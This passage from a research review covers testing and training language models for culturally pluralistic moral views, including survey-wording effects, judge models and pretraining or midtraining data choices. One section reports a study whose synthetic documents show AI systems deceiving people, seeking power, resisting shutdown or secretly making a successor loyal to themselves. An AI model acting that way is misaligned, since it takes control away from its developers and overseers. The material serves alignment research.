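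*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* found that alignment, whether by fine-tuning or by prompting, moves models toward longer responses that combine content that the base model would have spread across several samples. So when a distributional score worsens after SFT, the views may have moved into a single answer rather than disappeared.

### Order, wording and the missing middle option

Survey questions are easy to give to a model, but small changes in format can shift its answers. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) put 180 questions from international surveys to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They reversed the order of the answers and varied whether the model had to reply with a number or with the text of the option, neither of which affects the meaning. On a scale from 0 to 1, the resulting shifts often exceeded 0.114,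 the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the data. A developer who used one order before training and the other afterwards could easily mistake the effect of the order for a cultural change larger than the usual difference between countries.

The remedy is to ask every question in both orders and in several wordings, average the results, and report how much they vary. Khan and colleagues also recommend registering the test plan in advance, as social scientists do, so that nobody can pick the format that gives the most favorable result. The questions should also cover many topics, because when the researchers grouped countries using only one or two cultural dimensions, the groups matched those from all six little better than chance.

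The answer options in a question can create a preference or hide one. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose between saving lives in different countries. Earlier work on this question had reported that GPT-4o valued some nationalities above others. GPT-4o ranked the countries when given a four-point scale with no neutral option, but chose "No preference" every time on a five-point scale. Similarly, 30% of Japanese respondents said gambling is "not a moral issue", and a question without that option would force their view into a yes or a no.

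Multiple-choice tests also differ from what users see. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) points out that most tests of models' opinions use multiple choice and so don't cover answers to open-ended prompts. A model may choose "unacceptable" in a survey but write three even-handed paragraphs in a chat. Free text takes more work to score, but developers need it to support a claim about what users receive. For fixed answers, a tester can get percentages by sampling responses, reading the probability of the first token or asking the model to state them. Wu and Bodhwani warn against treating these methods as interchangeable, and the developer has to use the same one before and after training.

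### Language as a stand-in for culture

Many tests change the language of the prompt and assume this also changes the culture. This is somewhat realistic, since a Danish user writes in Danish and rarely mentions being Danish. But Portuguese speakers in Brazil and Portugal have different values, and a model that answers in fluent Danish may still give American opinions.

Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, tested this with three of Google's Gemma models and three OpenAI models in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese. Without naming a country, they asked each model to imagine surveying ten random people about a topic. GPT-3.5-turbo then labelled each imagined reply as for or against, which gave the share in favour. They compared these shares with the World Values Survey and the European Values Study using a rank correlation.

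Better language skills did not reliably bring better alignment with human opinion. For Gemma, alignment improved with language skill in all four languages. For OpenAI's models, it did so only in English, and in Dutch it got worse. Five of the six models were closer to American opinion than to local opinion in Dutch, compared with three in Danish and none in Portuguese. The highest correlations with human opinion were only around 0.4.

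How consistently a model answered the same topic predicted its alignment better than its language ability did, partly because an unstable measurement can't correlate strongly with anything. The metric is also a rank correlation, which compares only the order of topics, so a model that put support for every topic 20 points too low would still score a perfect 1. Asking a model to imagine ten people's replies arguably tests what it knows about public opinion more than what it says by default.

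*Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) covered far more languages with a much narrower kind of question. Its data set, MultiTP, adapts the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected about 40 million judgements on whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. The team wrote 460 dilemmas in English, translated them into 107 languages with Google Translate, and presented the two options in both orders, for a total of 98,440 prompts. To stop models from refusing, they began each response with a phrase that only a choice could complete.

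For each of 19 models, the researchers calculated how often it spared humans over pets, more lives over fewer, women over men, the young over the old, the fit over the less fit and people of high status over low. These six shares form a list, p, and misalignment is the straight-line distance between the model's list and the human one:

MIS = √ Σ (pᵢ model − pᵢ human)²

The maximum score is √6 (about 2.45). Only three models, all from the Llama 3 family, scored below 0.6, which is equivalent to missing by roughly 24 points on each dimension. GPT-4o Mini did worst because its choices were close to all-or-nothing. For example, it spared humans over pets 100% of the time, whereas people are less unanimous.

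Misalignment was not consistently higher in languages with fewer speakers. For Llama 3.1 70B, it was 0.58 in English, 0.38 in Chinese and 0.37 in Luxembourgish. Each model's preferences still varied by language, with standard deviations between 14.7 and 24.7 on the study's sensitivity measure. In a check in 14 languages, two Llama models chose the same option in at least four of five paraphrases for 75.9% of the dilemmas.

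Two features limit how well MultiTP measures pluralism. First, the team set the sampling temperature to zero, so the model gives one fixed choice per dilemma. A share of 70% means that the model spared the young in 70% of the *dilemmas*, whereas a human 70% also reflects people who disagree about the same dilemma. Second, the comparison between countries is approximate because the human data is grouped by country and the model data by language. Spain and Mexico are both compared with the same Spanish answers, so the model can't match both if Spaniards and Mexicans disagree.

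Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026), in *Clash of Languages*, used free text and separated the effect of language from that of the model. They tested every combination of 11 models, 16 languages and 14 political topics. For each combination, the model wrote ten passages for a position, ten against it and ten meant to be neutral, about 74,000 in all. The researchers converted the passages into numerical vectors, trained a simple classifier to tell a model's own "for" passages from its "against" passages, and measured where the neutral ones fell between the two.

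Differences linked to language explained 62% of the systematic variation in this neutral point, while differences between models explained 12%. But systematic variation made up only 12% of the total variation. The other 88% was between differently worded prompts for the same model, language and topic. Ten prompts per combination were enough to establish the overall pattern, but not to score a single combination reliably. Scores from one half of the prompts correlated at only 0.40 with scores from the other half.

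Most of the language effect was specific to particular topics, so no language shifted answers in the same direction on every topic. The pattern matched known cultural differences no better than chance. Changing the language therefore changes a model's answers, but there is little reason to expect them to move toward the views of that language's speakers. Each phrase had only one translation, so word choice may explain part of the effect. Swapping near-synonyms within a language moved the neutral point by 0.163, compared with 0.284 for changing the language. The method also compares each model with its own two extremes, not with any population, so it measures consistency and would not show whether a model's answers had moved closer to Indonesian views.

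To separate the effects of language and country, a developer can ask a question about gambling three ways: in Indonesian with no country named, in English with Indonesia named, and in Indonesian with the United States named. If the answer changes with the language but not with the country, the model has learned an association with Indonesian text, which won't benefit Indonesians who write in English.

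### Language models as judges

Free-text tests produce thousands of responses to judge, and the judge is usually another language model. Poole-Dayan and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose predicted ratings ranked the models much as people did (a correlation of 0.88). But its prompt included each participant's written view and their ratings of other responses to the same question. Predicting ratings from this information is easier than predicting them for a group the judge has no such data on.

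Nie, Omoomi and colleagues (2026) show in *PERSPECTRA* where a model judging coverage is likely to go wrong. They took 762 arguments on 100 topics from the debate site Kialo and had GPT-4o rewrite each one in five ways, in the style of Reddit comments. The best of 12 models correctly counted the distinct opinions in a mixed passage 36% of the time, compared with 44% for people. On the passages that every model miscounted, 71.5% of the wrong answers were too high, because models counted rephrasings as new opinions. Models also misread concessions. Of the 34 passages whose overall stance every model got wrong, 20 conceded a point to one side before arguing for the other.

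These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. Still, a judge with this tendency would reward a response for making the same point three times, so it is safer to give the judge a fixed list of views and ask about each one separately.

The judge's instructions can reverse a result. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) used a benchmark whose original prompt had the judge decide whether the whole response read like the user's own answer, which often favoured responses that took one side. The researchers changed the question to whether the response *contained* the user's view, which favours responses that present many views. Both questions are reasonable, but only the second measures Overton pluralism.

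The choice of judge also affects how high the scores are more than it affects which topics score worst. Amayuelas and colleagues had three models from different developers grade whether paired requests, for and against a position, got equally helpful responses. The share graded as even-handed ranged from 85.9% to 97.2% depending on the judge, but the same topics scored worst with all three. So a developer should use the same judge before and after training, rely on the change in scores rather than their absolute level, and compare a sample of the judge's grades with grades from people in the culture concerned. The judge should also be a different model from the one that chose the preferred answers in the training data. Otherwise, the test will partly measure how well the trained model learned to produce answers that the judge favors.

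### Training and testing on the same survey

If a developer writes training documents from the World Values Survey and then tests the model on the same survey, a better score may only show that the model memorised the answers. The overlap is often less obvious. For example, GlobalOpinionQA, a widely used test, combines questions from the World Values Survey and Pew. A model trained on PLURAL would be tested on some of the same source material, because PLURAL comes from the Integrated Values Survey, which includes World Values Survey data.

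Holding out some questions helps only if close paraphrases are held out too, since a model trained on "Is gambling ever justifiable?" has nearly seen "Is gambling morally acceptable?". It is better to hold out whole topics and whole countries. Held-out topics show whether a model that learned Indonesian views on gambling and divorce gets closer to Indonesian views on euthanasia. Held-out countries show whether training on Indonesia and Italy moves the model closer to Japanese views or further from them. Testing on a separate survey, like the GLOBE scores that Agarwal and colleagues used, is a further safeguard.

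None of this removes published results from the pretraining corpus, so a model may have been trained on the Pew figures before anyone added moral data. Testing the base model first shows how much it had already learned. Realistic requests for advice also help, because they are harder to answer from memory. A model that has memorised "89% unacceptable" must still produce advice for someone whose brother wants to borrow money for a poker tournament.

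### Values that nobody meant to change

Training on data about gambling might also make a model more deferential to parents or less tolerant of risk. A test that covers only gambling would miss these changes. Chen and Shen (2026), in *Value Alignment Tax*, propose testing all ten values in the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which include security, tradition, power and hedonism, before and after training. They generated 29,568 examples in which someone takes an action that supports or violates a value. The model rates each action on a five-point scale, and they convert the ratings to scores from −1 to 1.

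The change in the target value's average score is the gain. For every other value w, they calculate

shift per unit of gain = (change in w) / |gain|

Suppose training raises security by 0.20, raises tradition by 0.10 and lowers stimulation by 0.06. Dividing by the gain in security gives tradition a shift of 0.5 and stimulation a shift of −0.3. A second data set that raised security by the same amount with shifts of only 0.1 would be more precise. The ratio becomes useless when the gain is tiny. In one of Chen and Shen's SFT runs the final gain was −0.008, so a change of 0.04 in another value would appear as a shift of magnitude 5. It is better to report the raw changes as well.

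Averages can also hide changes that cancel out, such as when tradition rises in some scenarios and falls in others. Chen and Shen therefore correlate the changes in each pair of values across scenarios and combine the correlations into one number, the "tax". A high tax means that values change together, whether or not the changes are desirable. Their formula as written can't give a result below 1, because each value correlates perfectly with itself, but the reported figures are around 0.1. Chen and Shen must have used some other scaling, so the figures are useful only for comparison with one another.

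The team tested one small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, at six checkpoints each of SFT and DPO training meant to reduce its support for power. They write that SFT had the higher gain, but their figures show the opposite, with a best gain of 0.029 for SFT and 0.125 for DPO. DPO's gain peaked at checkpoint 240, so a developer who tested only the final model would have missed the better version. By the last checkpoint, 348, the gain had fallen to 0.109 and the tax had risen from 0.131 to 0.158.

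### When to test

The first test belongs before any moral data goes in, and the same questions should return after every stage.

| When | What to run |
|---|---|
| Base model, before adding data | Knowledge and distribution tests, written as text for the model to complete |
| After the stage that received the data | The same tests, plus untargeted values |
| After SFT | All of the above, plus steering, coverage and blind ratings in chat format |
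| After preference optimisation and reinforcement learning | The full set again |
| After fine-tuning on something unrelated, such as code | The full set again |

Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so a chat-style test would mostly measure instruction-following. A text-completion test with a few worked examples on other topics works at every stage, which allows a fair comparison between stages. Chat tests can start after SFT, and both formats should be used from then on.

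The repeated tests show how much of the improvement persists. Suppose midtraining on moral documents cuts the average TV distance from 0.20 to 0.10, and SFT raises it back to 0.16. Then 0.04 of the original 0.10 improvement remains, or 40%. But SFT might have brought the distance to 0.16 even without the documents, in which case none of their effect persisted. To check this, a matched control trained without the documents has to go through the same stages.

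Developers are most likely to skip testing how the model behaves after it is fine-tuned on unrelated data, because that fine-tuning happens after their own work is finished. A company that trains the downloaded model on customer-service chats has no reason to check how it answers questions about gambling. If those chats teach the model to answer in two sentences, it may stop presenting several views by default. A coverage score alone would record that as a loss of pluralism, even if the steering test showed that the model could still present each view when asked.

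## Adding the data during pretraining

A developer who controls pretraining can take moral texts from many cultures and change how often each source appears, rewrite or annotate the documents, or filter some of them out. Most evidence on whether these methods work comes from related kinds of data, such as local news, safety warnings and stories about well-behaved AI systems.

### What each action would do to moral texts

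Upweighting a source means showing its documents to the model more often than their natural share of the corpus. Suppose Indonesians wrote 5% of the English passages about gambling and Americans wrote the rest, and that both groups' passages match Pew polls in which 89% of Indonesians and 29% of Americans call gambling unacceptable. Overall, 32% of the passages condemn gambling. If the developer shows the model each Indonesian passage four times, the figure rises to 39%. A model that reproduces those shares will condemn gambling slightly more often for everyone, including Americans, because the repetition doesn't teach it which group holds which view.

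Developers can annotate a document to show where its views come from, for example by putting "Country: Indonesia" at the top or inserting a comment that explains which tradition an argument belongs to. They can go further and rewrite the document, such as by turning a fierce sermon into a calm summary of its argument. The summary may be easier to learn from, but it no longer shows how believers argue, and the model that wrote it may have softened the view as well as the tone.

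Filtering is the riskiest of the three for moral material. Safety filters look for hateful or dangerous text, and they may remove moral condemnation because people often express it harshly. A filter that removes more sermons than casino adverts changes the moral balance of the corpus without anyone intending it.

### Models trained on different sources

The most extreme way to choose sources is to leave out everything written after a certain date. Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model, learned only from English text published before 1930. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had 240 people predict the moral verdicts of either Talkie or a current model. Those who predicted Talkie's verdicts became less inclined to think that people in the past were more moral than people today. This suggests that the old sources produced noticeably old-fashioned verdicts.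 But Talkie is also smaller and less capable than the current model, and Yakura and colleagues point out that no available model differs from a historical one only in its cutoff date.

Old sources also bring old prejudices. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes small models trained on Polish text from before 1918. The models continued a period phrase meaning "The Jewish question in Galicia" with antisemitic newspaper prose, while the larger model continued a neutral news opening with a birth notice. These are single samples, but they show why a developer has to test prompts on sensitive subjects as well as neutral ones, which can miss the prejudice.

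Researchers have also compared existing models that learned from different languages. In an early example, AlKhamissi, AlKhamissi and colleagues (*Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, 2024) had four models answer 30 World Values Survey questions in the role of real respondents from Egypt and the United States. The most useful comparison is between LLaMA-2-Chat, which learned mostly from English, and AceGPT-Chat, a version further trained on Arabic and English. AceGPT-Chat gave the Egyptian respondent's exact answer 29.7% of the time, compared with 24.5% for LLaMA-2-Chat. It matched American respondents less often, at 27.7% compared with 36.7%.

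With partial credit for near misses, the Egyptian score rose by only 1.5 points while the American score fell by 10.3. The extra training therefore moved the model away from American answers much more than towards Egyptian ones. Because this training came after LLaMA-2's pretraining, the comparison can't show what more Arabic in the original corpus would have done. A later study, *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025), found no convincing evidence that multilingual models capture cultural differences in moral judgement better than monolingual ones.

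*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) traced OLMo-2-32B's moral answers back to its training data by searching for passages that matched the model's output. Most matches came from pretraining, although answers in languages other than English drew more on later stages. This is weak evidence that pretraining determines the answers, because pretraining supplies nearly all the text available to match. The matches were also sparse and occurred mostly in the model's explanations rather than its final decisions.

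*MAPLE* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026) has the best controls, although it concerns local facts. The researchers trained models from scratch on 41.9 billion tokens of English-language news. Some models were trained with each article's web address, country and continent placed before its text, and others on the same articles without these labels. The researchers then named a country in the prompt and asked both kinds of model questions whose answers depend on the country, such as which agency publishes the census. They checked whether the preferred answer changed when the country did.

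Training with labels raised the rate of correct switching from 6.0% to 7.8% for models with 1 billion parameters, and from 21.4% to 24.1% for models with 3 billion. The labels helped slightly, but model size made a larger difference. A separate comparison found larger gains in accuracy, of 6.7 points for the smaller models and 9.2 for the larger ones. But in that comparison, only the models trained with labels were given the country in the prompt, so the gains combine the effects of the training and of naming the country.

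Mukherjee and colleagues also trained separate models, each on news from a single continent. Each model predicted new articles from its own continent better than articles from elsewhere, so the models did learn something regional from their sources. They could have learned place names, football clubs or newspaper style as easily as moral attitudes.

Country labels on moral data would most plausibly help steerable pluralism. A model trained on thousands of arguments labelled "Indonesia" is more likely to produce one like them when a prompt contains that label. The labels don't determine what the model should answer when a prompt names no country. They could also make stereotyping worse, because the same label covers Indonesians who disagree with each other.

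No published study appears to have pretrained otherwise identical models on different mixtures of moral texts from several cultures and then compared their answers to moral questions. The case for adding such texts during pretraining therefore depends on more general claims about its effects.

### Why start so early?

*Positive Alignment* recommends upweighting ethical material from many cultures and writing synthetic examples where little natural text exists. Its claim that cultural competence settles before fine-tuning is weakly supported. One of the three works it cites, TruthfulQA, tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. It compared models of different sizes but did not track any of them through training. Even if the claim is right, a model's default answer may still change later in training.

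A more practical argument is that many countries and communities build on the same few base models. If a base model was trained on almost no Indonesian moral argument, every Indonesian developer who adapts it has to supply that material. Including it in pretraining lets them concentrate on how the model should use it. This argument holds even if later training fully determines the model's default behavior.

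Some advocates also think that the order of moral lessons matters, as it does for children. They expect a model that first learns simple ideas such as harm, trust and coercion to recognise them in the novels and news stories it processes later, and so to learn more about morality from the rest of the corpus. Harder cases, such as conflicts between honesty and kindness, would come later. No one has tested the full sequence. The proposal also assumes that cultures agree on what the simple ideas are. Some people would teach purity or duty to parents first, and a model that learned harm first might always treat those as special cases of harm.

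That durability is supposed to be the benefit of starting early. It is also a cost if the developer gets the first lessons wrong.

### Documents about how AI systems behave

The clearest demonstration that a small amount of pretraining text can change a model's choices concerns the conduct of AI systems and has nothing to do with cultural morality. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, wanted to know whether a model behaves worse because its corpus is full of stories and articles about AI systems behaving badly. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining, in four conditions:

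- The unfiltered model saw the ordinary corpus.
- The filtered model saw a corpus without most discussion of AI. A list of blocked terms flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, and the team replaced it with other documents from the same corpus.
- The "misalignment upsampled" model saw the ordinary corpus plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems deceive people, seek power or resist shutdown.
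- The "alignment upsampled" model saw the ordinary corpus plus the same proportion of documents in which AI systems face similar temptations and behave well.

To test the models, the team used 4,174 questions that each offered an AI system a good option and a bad but tempting one. In one question, the system is designing its successor and can make the successor loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the system's own. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions, with roughly 2,800 documents per question in each direction. The other 1,503 questions came from textbook chapters, and the team wrote no documents for them.

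The table gives the share of bad choices. The last column gives results on the first set of questions after identical supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation, with a prompt describing the model as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

| Model | Questions with matching documents | Held-out questions | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 28% |
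| Misalignment upsampled | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Alignment upsampled | 9% | 6% | 9% |

Adding the good examples had a much larger effect than removing the bad ones, and the effect survived post-training. Filtering did help here, but maybe only because the filtered model hadn't learned a clear pattern of how AI systems behave. Its answers on personality tests were closer to random than the other models'.

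Oddly, the model in the third row, which had extra documents about misbehaviour, ended up better after post-training than the unfiltered model. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing a lot of bad behaviour gives later training a clearer target. This is one result from one run, but if their explanation is right, adding a moral view to the corpus doesn't commit the model to that view, and may even make it easier to train the model away from it.

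There are good reasons to doubt that moral texts from many cultures would have an effect this large. The documents that produced this effect and the test that measured it both describe an AI system making a choice, so the model only has to apply what it read about AI systems to itself. An essay about gambling by an Indonesian grandmother describes what Indonesian grandmothers think, and training on it could improve the model's imitation of her without changing the assistant's own answers. A closer equivalent would be documents in which an AI system gives good answers to moral questions from people in different countries, but someone would have to decide which answers are good.

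The synthetic documents also all supported the same conclusion. Pluralistic data would include good arguments for opposite conclusions, so a lower score on a two-option test would no longer mean success.

The form of the text seems to matter too. In a side experiment, the team replaced the documents with fiction during midtraining, including classic novels rewritten to give the hero a loyal AI companion. The stories were much less effective than the direct descriptions. They had more plot and scenery per useful sentence and were less like the test questions, so it is unclear which difference mattered. Still, teaching a moral tradition mainly through its stories may work poorly.

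### Throughout training, or only at the end?

Tice and colleagues also varied when they added the good documents. They added them throughout pretraining and midtraining for one model, only in midtraining for another, and after midtraining for a third. The third model's documents came in 1 billion tokens of continued pretraining, half synthetic documents and half ordinary data. The results below are for the questions with matching documents.

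| When the model saw the documents | Synthetic tokens | Bad choices before post-training | After post-training, no system prompt | After post-training, with the helpful-and-harmless prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 44.7% | 34.9% | 33.5% |
| Throughout | 5.5 billion | 9.2% | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 6.0% | 24.2% | 13.8% |
| Continued pretraining at the end | 0.5 billion | 0.9% | 15.2% | 9.4% |

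Among the base models, adding the documents later worked better. Post-training erased much of that advantage, and the model trained on the documents throughout came out slightly ahead. Its lead over continued pretraining was only 2 points without a system prompt, which is not much more than the variation between differently worded prompts, and practically nothing with one. The order reversed when the team repeated the experiment on the filtered corpus. Without a system prompt, the model trained on the documents throughout made bad choices 15.6% of the time, compared with 11.9% for continued pretraining.

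The midtraining-only result is harder to explain. That model was trained on as many synthetic tokens as the continued-pretraining model, and earlier, but it kept less of the improvement. These results fit neither a simple rule that earlier data persists better nor the opposite rule. Adding half a billion tokens at the end achieved nearly as much as spreading eleven times as many over the whole run, which is useful for a developer on a budget.

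Average scores on seven tests of general ability fell from 49% to 45% for the model that saw the extra documents throughout, and to 47% for the two later versions. Most of the drop came from a few tests, such as an easy science test on which the first model fell from 85% to 74%. Tice and colleagues trained each version once, so some of these differences, in ability and in behaviour, may come from chance. The paper's error bars reflect different wordings of the questions and don't measure variation between training runs.

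### Starting after 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, studied timing within pretraining. Their data concerned harmful content, so there was again only one right direction to train in. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens, starting with web text that a filter had classed as safe. After 0%, 20% or 60% of the tokens, they added three kinds of safety data: harmful passages rewritten to explain the danger, conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and harmful passages with a special warning tag scattered through them. They trained a fourth model only on the safe text.

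The best starting point depended on how the finished model generated its answers. With ordinary sampling, where the model picks each token from the ten most likely ones, starting at 20% or 60% usually produced the safest models. The model that had seen only safe text was the least safe before fine-tuning. After further training on maths problems, which tends to weaken safety behaviour, starting at about 20% gave the best results.

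The team also used SafeBeam, a method that works on ten partial answers at a time and repeatedly discards the half most likely to continue with the warning tag. With this method, starting at 0% was usually best. This is probably because SafeBeam relies on the model predicting accurately where the tag belongs, and a model that starts at 0% has the longest time to learn this. Safe and harmful text were also easiest to tell apart in the internal activations of models that had seen the tags from the start.

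This pattern did not hold when attackers added optimised strings of text to their requests. Under SafeBeam, the models that started at 20% or 60% resisted these attacks better than the one that started at 0%.

It is less clear why ordinary sampling favours a later start. Sam and colleagues suspect that a model needs a general grasp of language before it can learn more than shallow rules about safety. Their guess fits poorly with the idea that moral lessons should come first. The experiment also doesn't isolate timing, because an earlier start means more safety data in total, although the researchers note that more data did not consistently make the models safer.

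These results suggest that developers should decide how people will use the labels before deciding when to add them. There is some reason to include country tags from the start of pretraining if the developer plans to steer the finished model with them. But the results give no reason to think that starting then is best if users will ask their questions without tags.

### Attaching moral reflections to documents

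*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* annotates pretraining documents to shape the assistant. A language model read part of a web document and wrote a short first-person reflection on it, guided by a written constitution. A reflection on a racist forum post, for instance, might explain what is wrong with the post and cite the relevant article of the constitution. The researchers inserted these reflections into about 51 million documents, with the selected text split evenly between harmful and harmless. Each reflection followed the same marker that later introduces the assistant's replies in a chat. The reflections averaged 53 tokens and made up only 0.55% of the training tokens.

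The main experiment pretrained models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. One model trained on the reflections from the start of pretraining, another only in midtraining, and a third in both stages. The first two models trained on exactly the same reflections, so this is a better test of timing than the two earlier ones. The midtraining-only model did process the surrounding documents a second time, but only as context. All models then had the same fine-tuning, on responses in the style of the reflections.

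Adding reflections early made a large difference to moral choices. On dilemmas that the training data didn't cover, the model trained on reflections from the start chose the risky option about 19 percentage points less often than the model given them in midtraining, which did no better than a model without reflections. The early model also ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, whereas the midtraining model favoured learning and creativity. Adding reflections in midtraining worked at least as well for resisting attempts to extract harmful answers.

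This seems to contradict Tice and colleagues, who found that documents added late in training worked nearly as well as those added early. The results may differ because of how closely the training data matched the test. Tice's documents described the same kinds of situation as the test questions, including the held-out ones, while the reflections commented on ordinary web pages and the test dilemmas were about AI systems. Early training may matter most when the model has to apply a value to a new kind of situation, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

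The benefit on the dilemmas also depended on the later fine-tuning, and most of it disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned on ordinary responses instead of ones that matched the reflections. They did find some direct transfer from pretraining. After they removed every fine-tuning example that cited a particular article of the constitution, the model still cited that article 21% as often as before, averaged over five articles, while a model trained without the reflections never cited it. Further training on chemistry texts weakened the values of all the models, but those trained on reflections from the start kept their advantage.

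### Whose reflections?

The constitution in that experiment describes one set of values, and one model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, wrote all the reflections. A pluralistic version would need a different design for each kind of pluralism. For example, a web page might describe a man who wins the lottery and buys his mother a house.

For Overton pluralism, the reflection could describe the disagreement: "Some people would be glad for him, and others would say that the money came from people who could not afford to lose it." This fits the existing method most easily because it keeps a single assistant with a single voice. The main constraint is space, since 53 tokens don't leave room for many views.

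For steerable pluralism, different documents could contain reflections by an Indonesian Muslim, an Italian Catholic or an American libertarian, each with its own label. For distributional pluralism, the reflections would be unlabeled, and each view would appear as often as it does in a survey. The model would then learn an assistant that condemns the lottery in some documents and cheers for the winner in others. Nobody knows whether fine-tuning would preserve that mix of views or narrow it to the one most like the fine-tuning data.

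Notes that describe a culture from the outside, such as "Many Indonesians would disapprove of this," may teach a model about moral views, but there is little reason to expect them to change its default. When the researchers tried third-person reflections on a smaller model, it followed the constitution hardly any better than a model with no reflections. Summaries of the documents did no better.

A language model has to write nearly all of the 51 million reflections, because one person spending a minute on each would need more than 400 working years. But the model's idea of an Indonesian Muslim, for example, may be what the developer wants to correct. A sensible precaution would be to have people from each culture write a few thousand reflections, use these to guide the model, and ask other people from the same culture to check a sample of the output.

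Choosing the documents requires the same care. In the original experiment, a safety classifier selected the harmful half. It would find violent threats but would probably miss a cheerful article about putting an elderly parent in a care home, which some readers would think needs moral comment much more.

### What a pretraining experiment costs

Each of Tice and colleagues' models took about 20,000 hours on H100 GPUs, including post-training. At their assumed price of $1.75 an hour, each model cost $35,000, and the four main conditions cost $140,000. A simple cultural version of the experiment would cost $210,000 for three runs with the moral texts and three matched control runs, repeated to measure chance variation. Experiments that add the data later in training cost much less because they can start from a finished pretraining run, as the team did when testing midtraining and continued pretraining.

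Smaller models cost much less to train, but they may not show the effect. If cost is proportional to parameters times tokens, one of the 1-billion-parameter *MAPLE* models would cost about $400 at the same price. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* also tested models with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, which would cost roughly $1,600 each by this estimate. At that size, seeing the reflections from the start rather than in midtraining improved the dilemma results by only about 4 points, compared with the 19 points in the larger models, which would cost around $14,000 each. A team that finds no effect in small models should therefore repeat the comparison at a larger size before giving up on early data. If it can afford only small models, it should probably spend its money on a later stage.

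## Adding the data in midtraining

A team that can't afford to pretrain a model can download a pretrained base model and continue training it on its own documents. These experiments have added between about 1 million and 1 billion tokens, compared with the trillions used in pretraining. The published ones concern how AI systems should behave, compassion for animals and, in one case, cheese. None appears to have used the moral views of several cultures, so they provide indirect evidence about pluralistic moral data.

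### From a short description to a trained model

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, invented a world in which AI clerks assign trading voyages to ships' crews, and generated documents about how the clerks choose. Their procedure is a useful template:

1. Write a short description of the facts, rules or motives that the documents should convey.
2. Cross a list of subject areas with a list of document types. The team used 36 areas and 68 types, including incident reports, newspaper articles and oral histories, which gave 2,448 combinations.
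3. Have a language model draft documents for each combination, criticise each draft and rewrite it. A model acting as judge then checks that the result gets the rule right and reads like a real document.
4. Mix the documents with an equal amount of ordinary text, and train the base model on the mixture with the next-token loss.
5. Apply the usual post-training.

The team needed two sets of documents, one in which the clerks follow a charter and one in which they maximise profit. A model that was given neither motive planned the title, audience and format of every document. Another model then wrote each document twice, once per motive. A developer could do the same for two moral traditions, with a newspaper column, a family letter and a school lesson from each side. This would rule out one side simply having livelier documents.

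Developers can also select from existing texts. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) proposes placing each document on a map of Schwartz's values, keeping documents close to a target profile and showing the model fewer that support the unwanted profile. It recommends this only when changes that take fewer resources have failed. The method uses one target profile, so a developer who wanted both Indonesian and American views would need a separate target for each.

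Midtraining is easy to get wrong. A team at Google DeepMind spent many weeks using it to try to train Gemini 3 Flash to have a list of desirable traits, and the early attempts often made the model much worse at ordinary tasks. Starting from a pretrained checkpoint instead of a chat-trained model seemed to help, as did writing a fuller description of the traits, including how to trade them off and when not to show them. The team did not test these two changes separately.

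The same team trained a model on an early batch of chat examples in which the assistant asked for clarification whenever a question was vague. Each example was reasonable, but the model asked for clarification even when the question was "What is 1+1?". The team learned from this to look for patterns across a whole data set. The researchers think midtraining documents carry the same risk. If the assistant in a corpus constantly points out that cultures disagree, the trained model might do so even when someone asks about train times. The corpus therefore also needs documents in which the assistant just answers the question.

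### How reasons change what demonstrations teach

Fine-tuning examples usually fit more than one explanation. A model trained to prefer cream cheese to Brie might learn to prefer cheap things, or American things, or nothing beyond that choice of cheese. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested whether documents can determine which lesson the model learns.

They wrote two versions of a model spec, a document that describes how a model should behave. One explained the cheese preferences by affordability, the other by attachment to American culture. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on synthetic documents about the first spec and another on documents about the second, then fine-tuned both on the same conversations about cheese. The first model preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion. The second took more pro-American positions on economic and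 cultural questions. Models trained on the documents but not the cheese conversations showed these values less strongly.

A plausible explanation is that many changes to a model's weights would make the approved cheese answers more likely. After training on documents that connect cheese with affordability, a change that favours cheap things in general may be one of the easiest to make.

When Baines and colleagues repeated the experiment on six models, the effect was less consistent. They pointed out that documents about American values can influence a model in two ways. The documents might make it more pro-American by themselves, or they might change what it learns from the cheese. To isolate the second effect, they calculated

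interaction = T(documents and cheese) − T(cheese only) − T(documents only) + T(neither)

where T measures how strongly the model expresses the value. Suppose a model gives pro-American answers 50% of the time with neither kind of training, 55% with the cheese, 60% with the documents and 75% with both. Adding the separate gains of 5 and 10 points would give only 65%, so the interaction is the remaining 10 points.

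Across the twelve combinations of six models and two values, the interaction was clearly positive in six, borderline in one and indistinguishable from zero in five. Llama had a strong interaction for American values (16 points) but none for affordability. In three models, the American documents worked better without the cheese data. Each case is a single training run, and the team had to reconstruct some of the original materials, which may explain part of the inconsistency. Still, a developer can't count on the effect appearing in any particular model.

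### One verdict, two traditions

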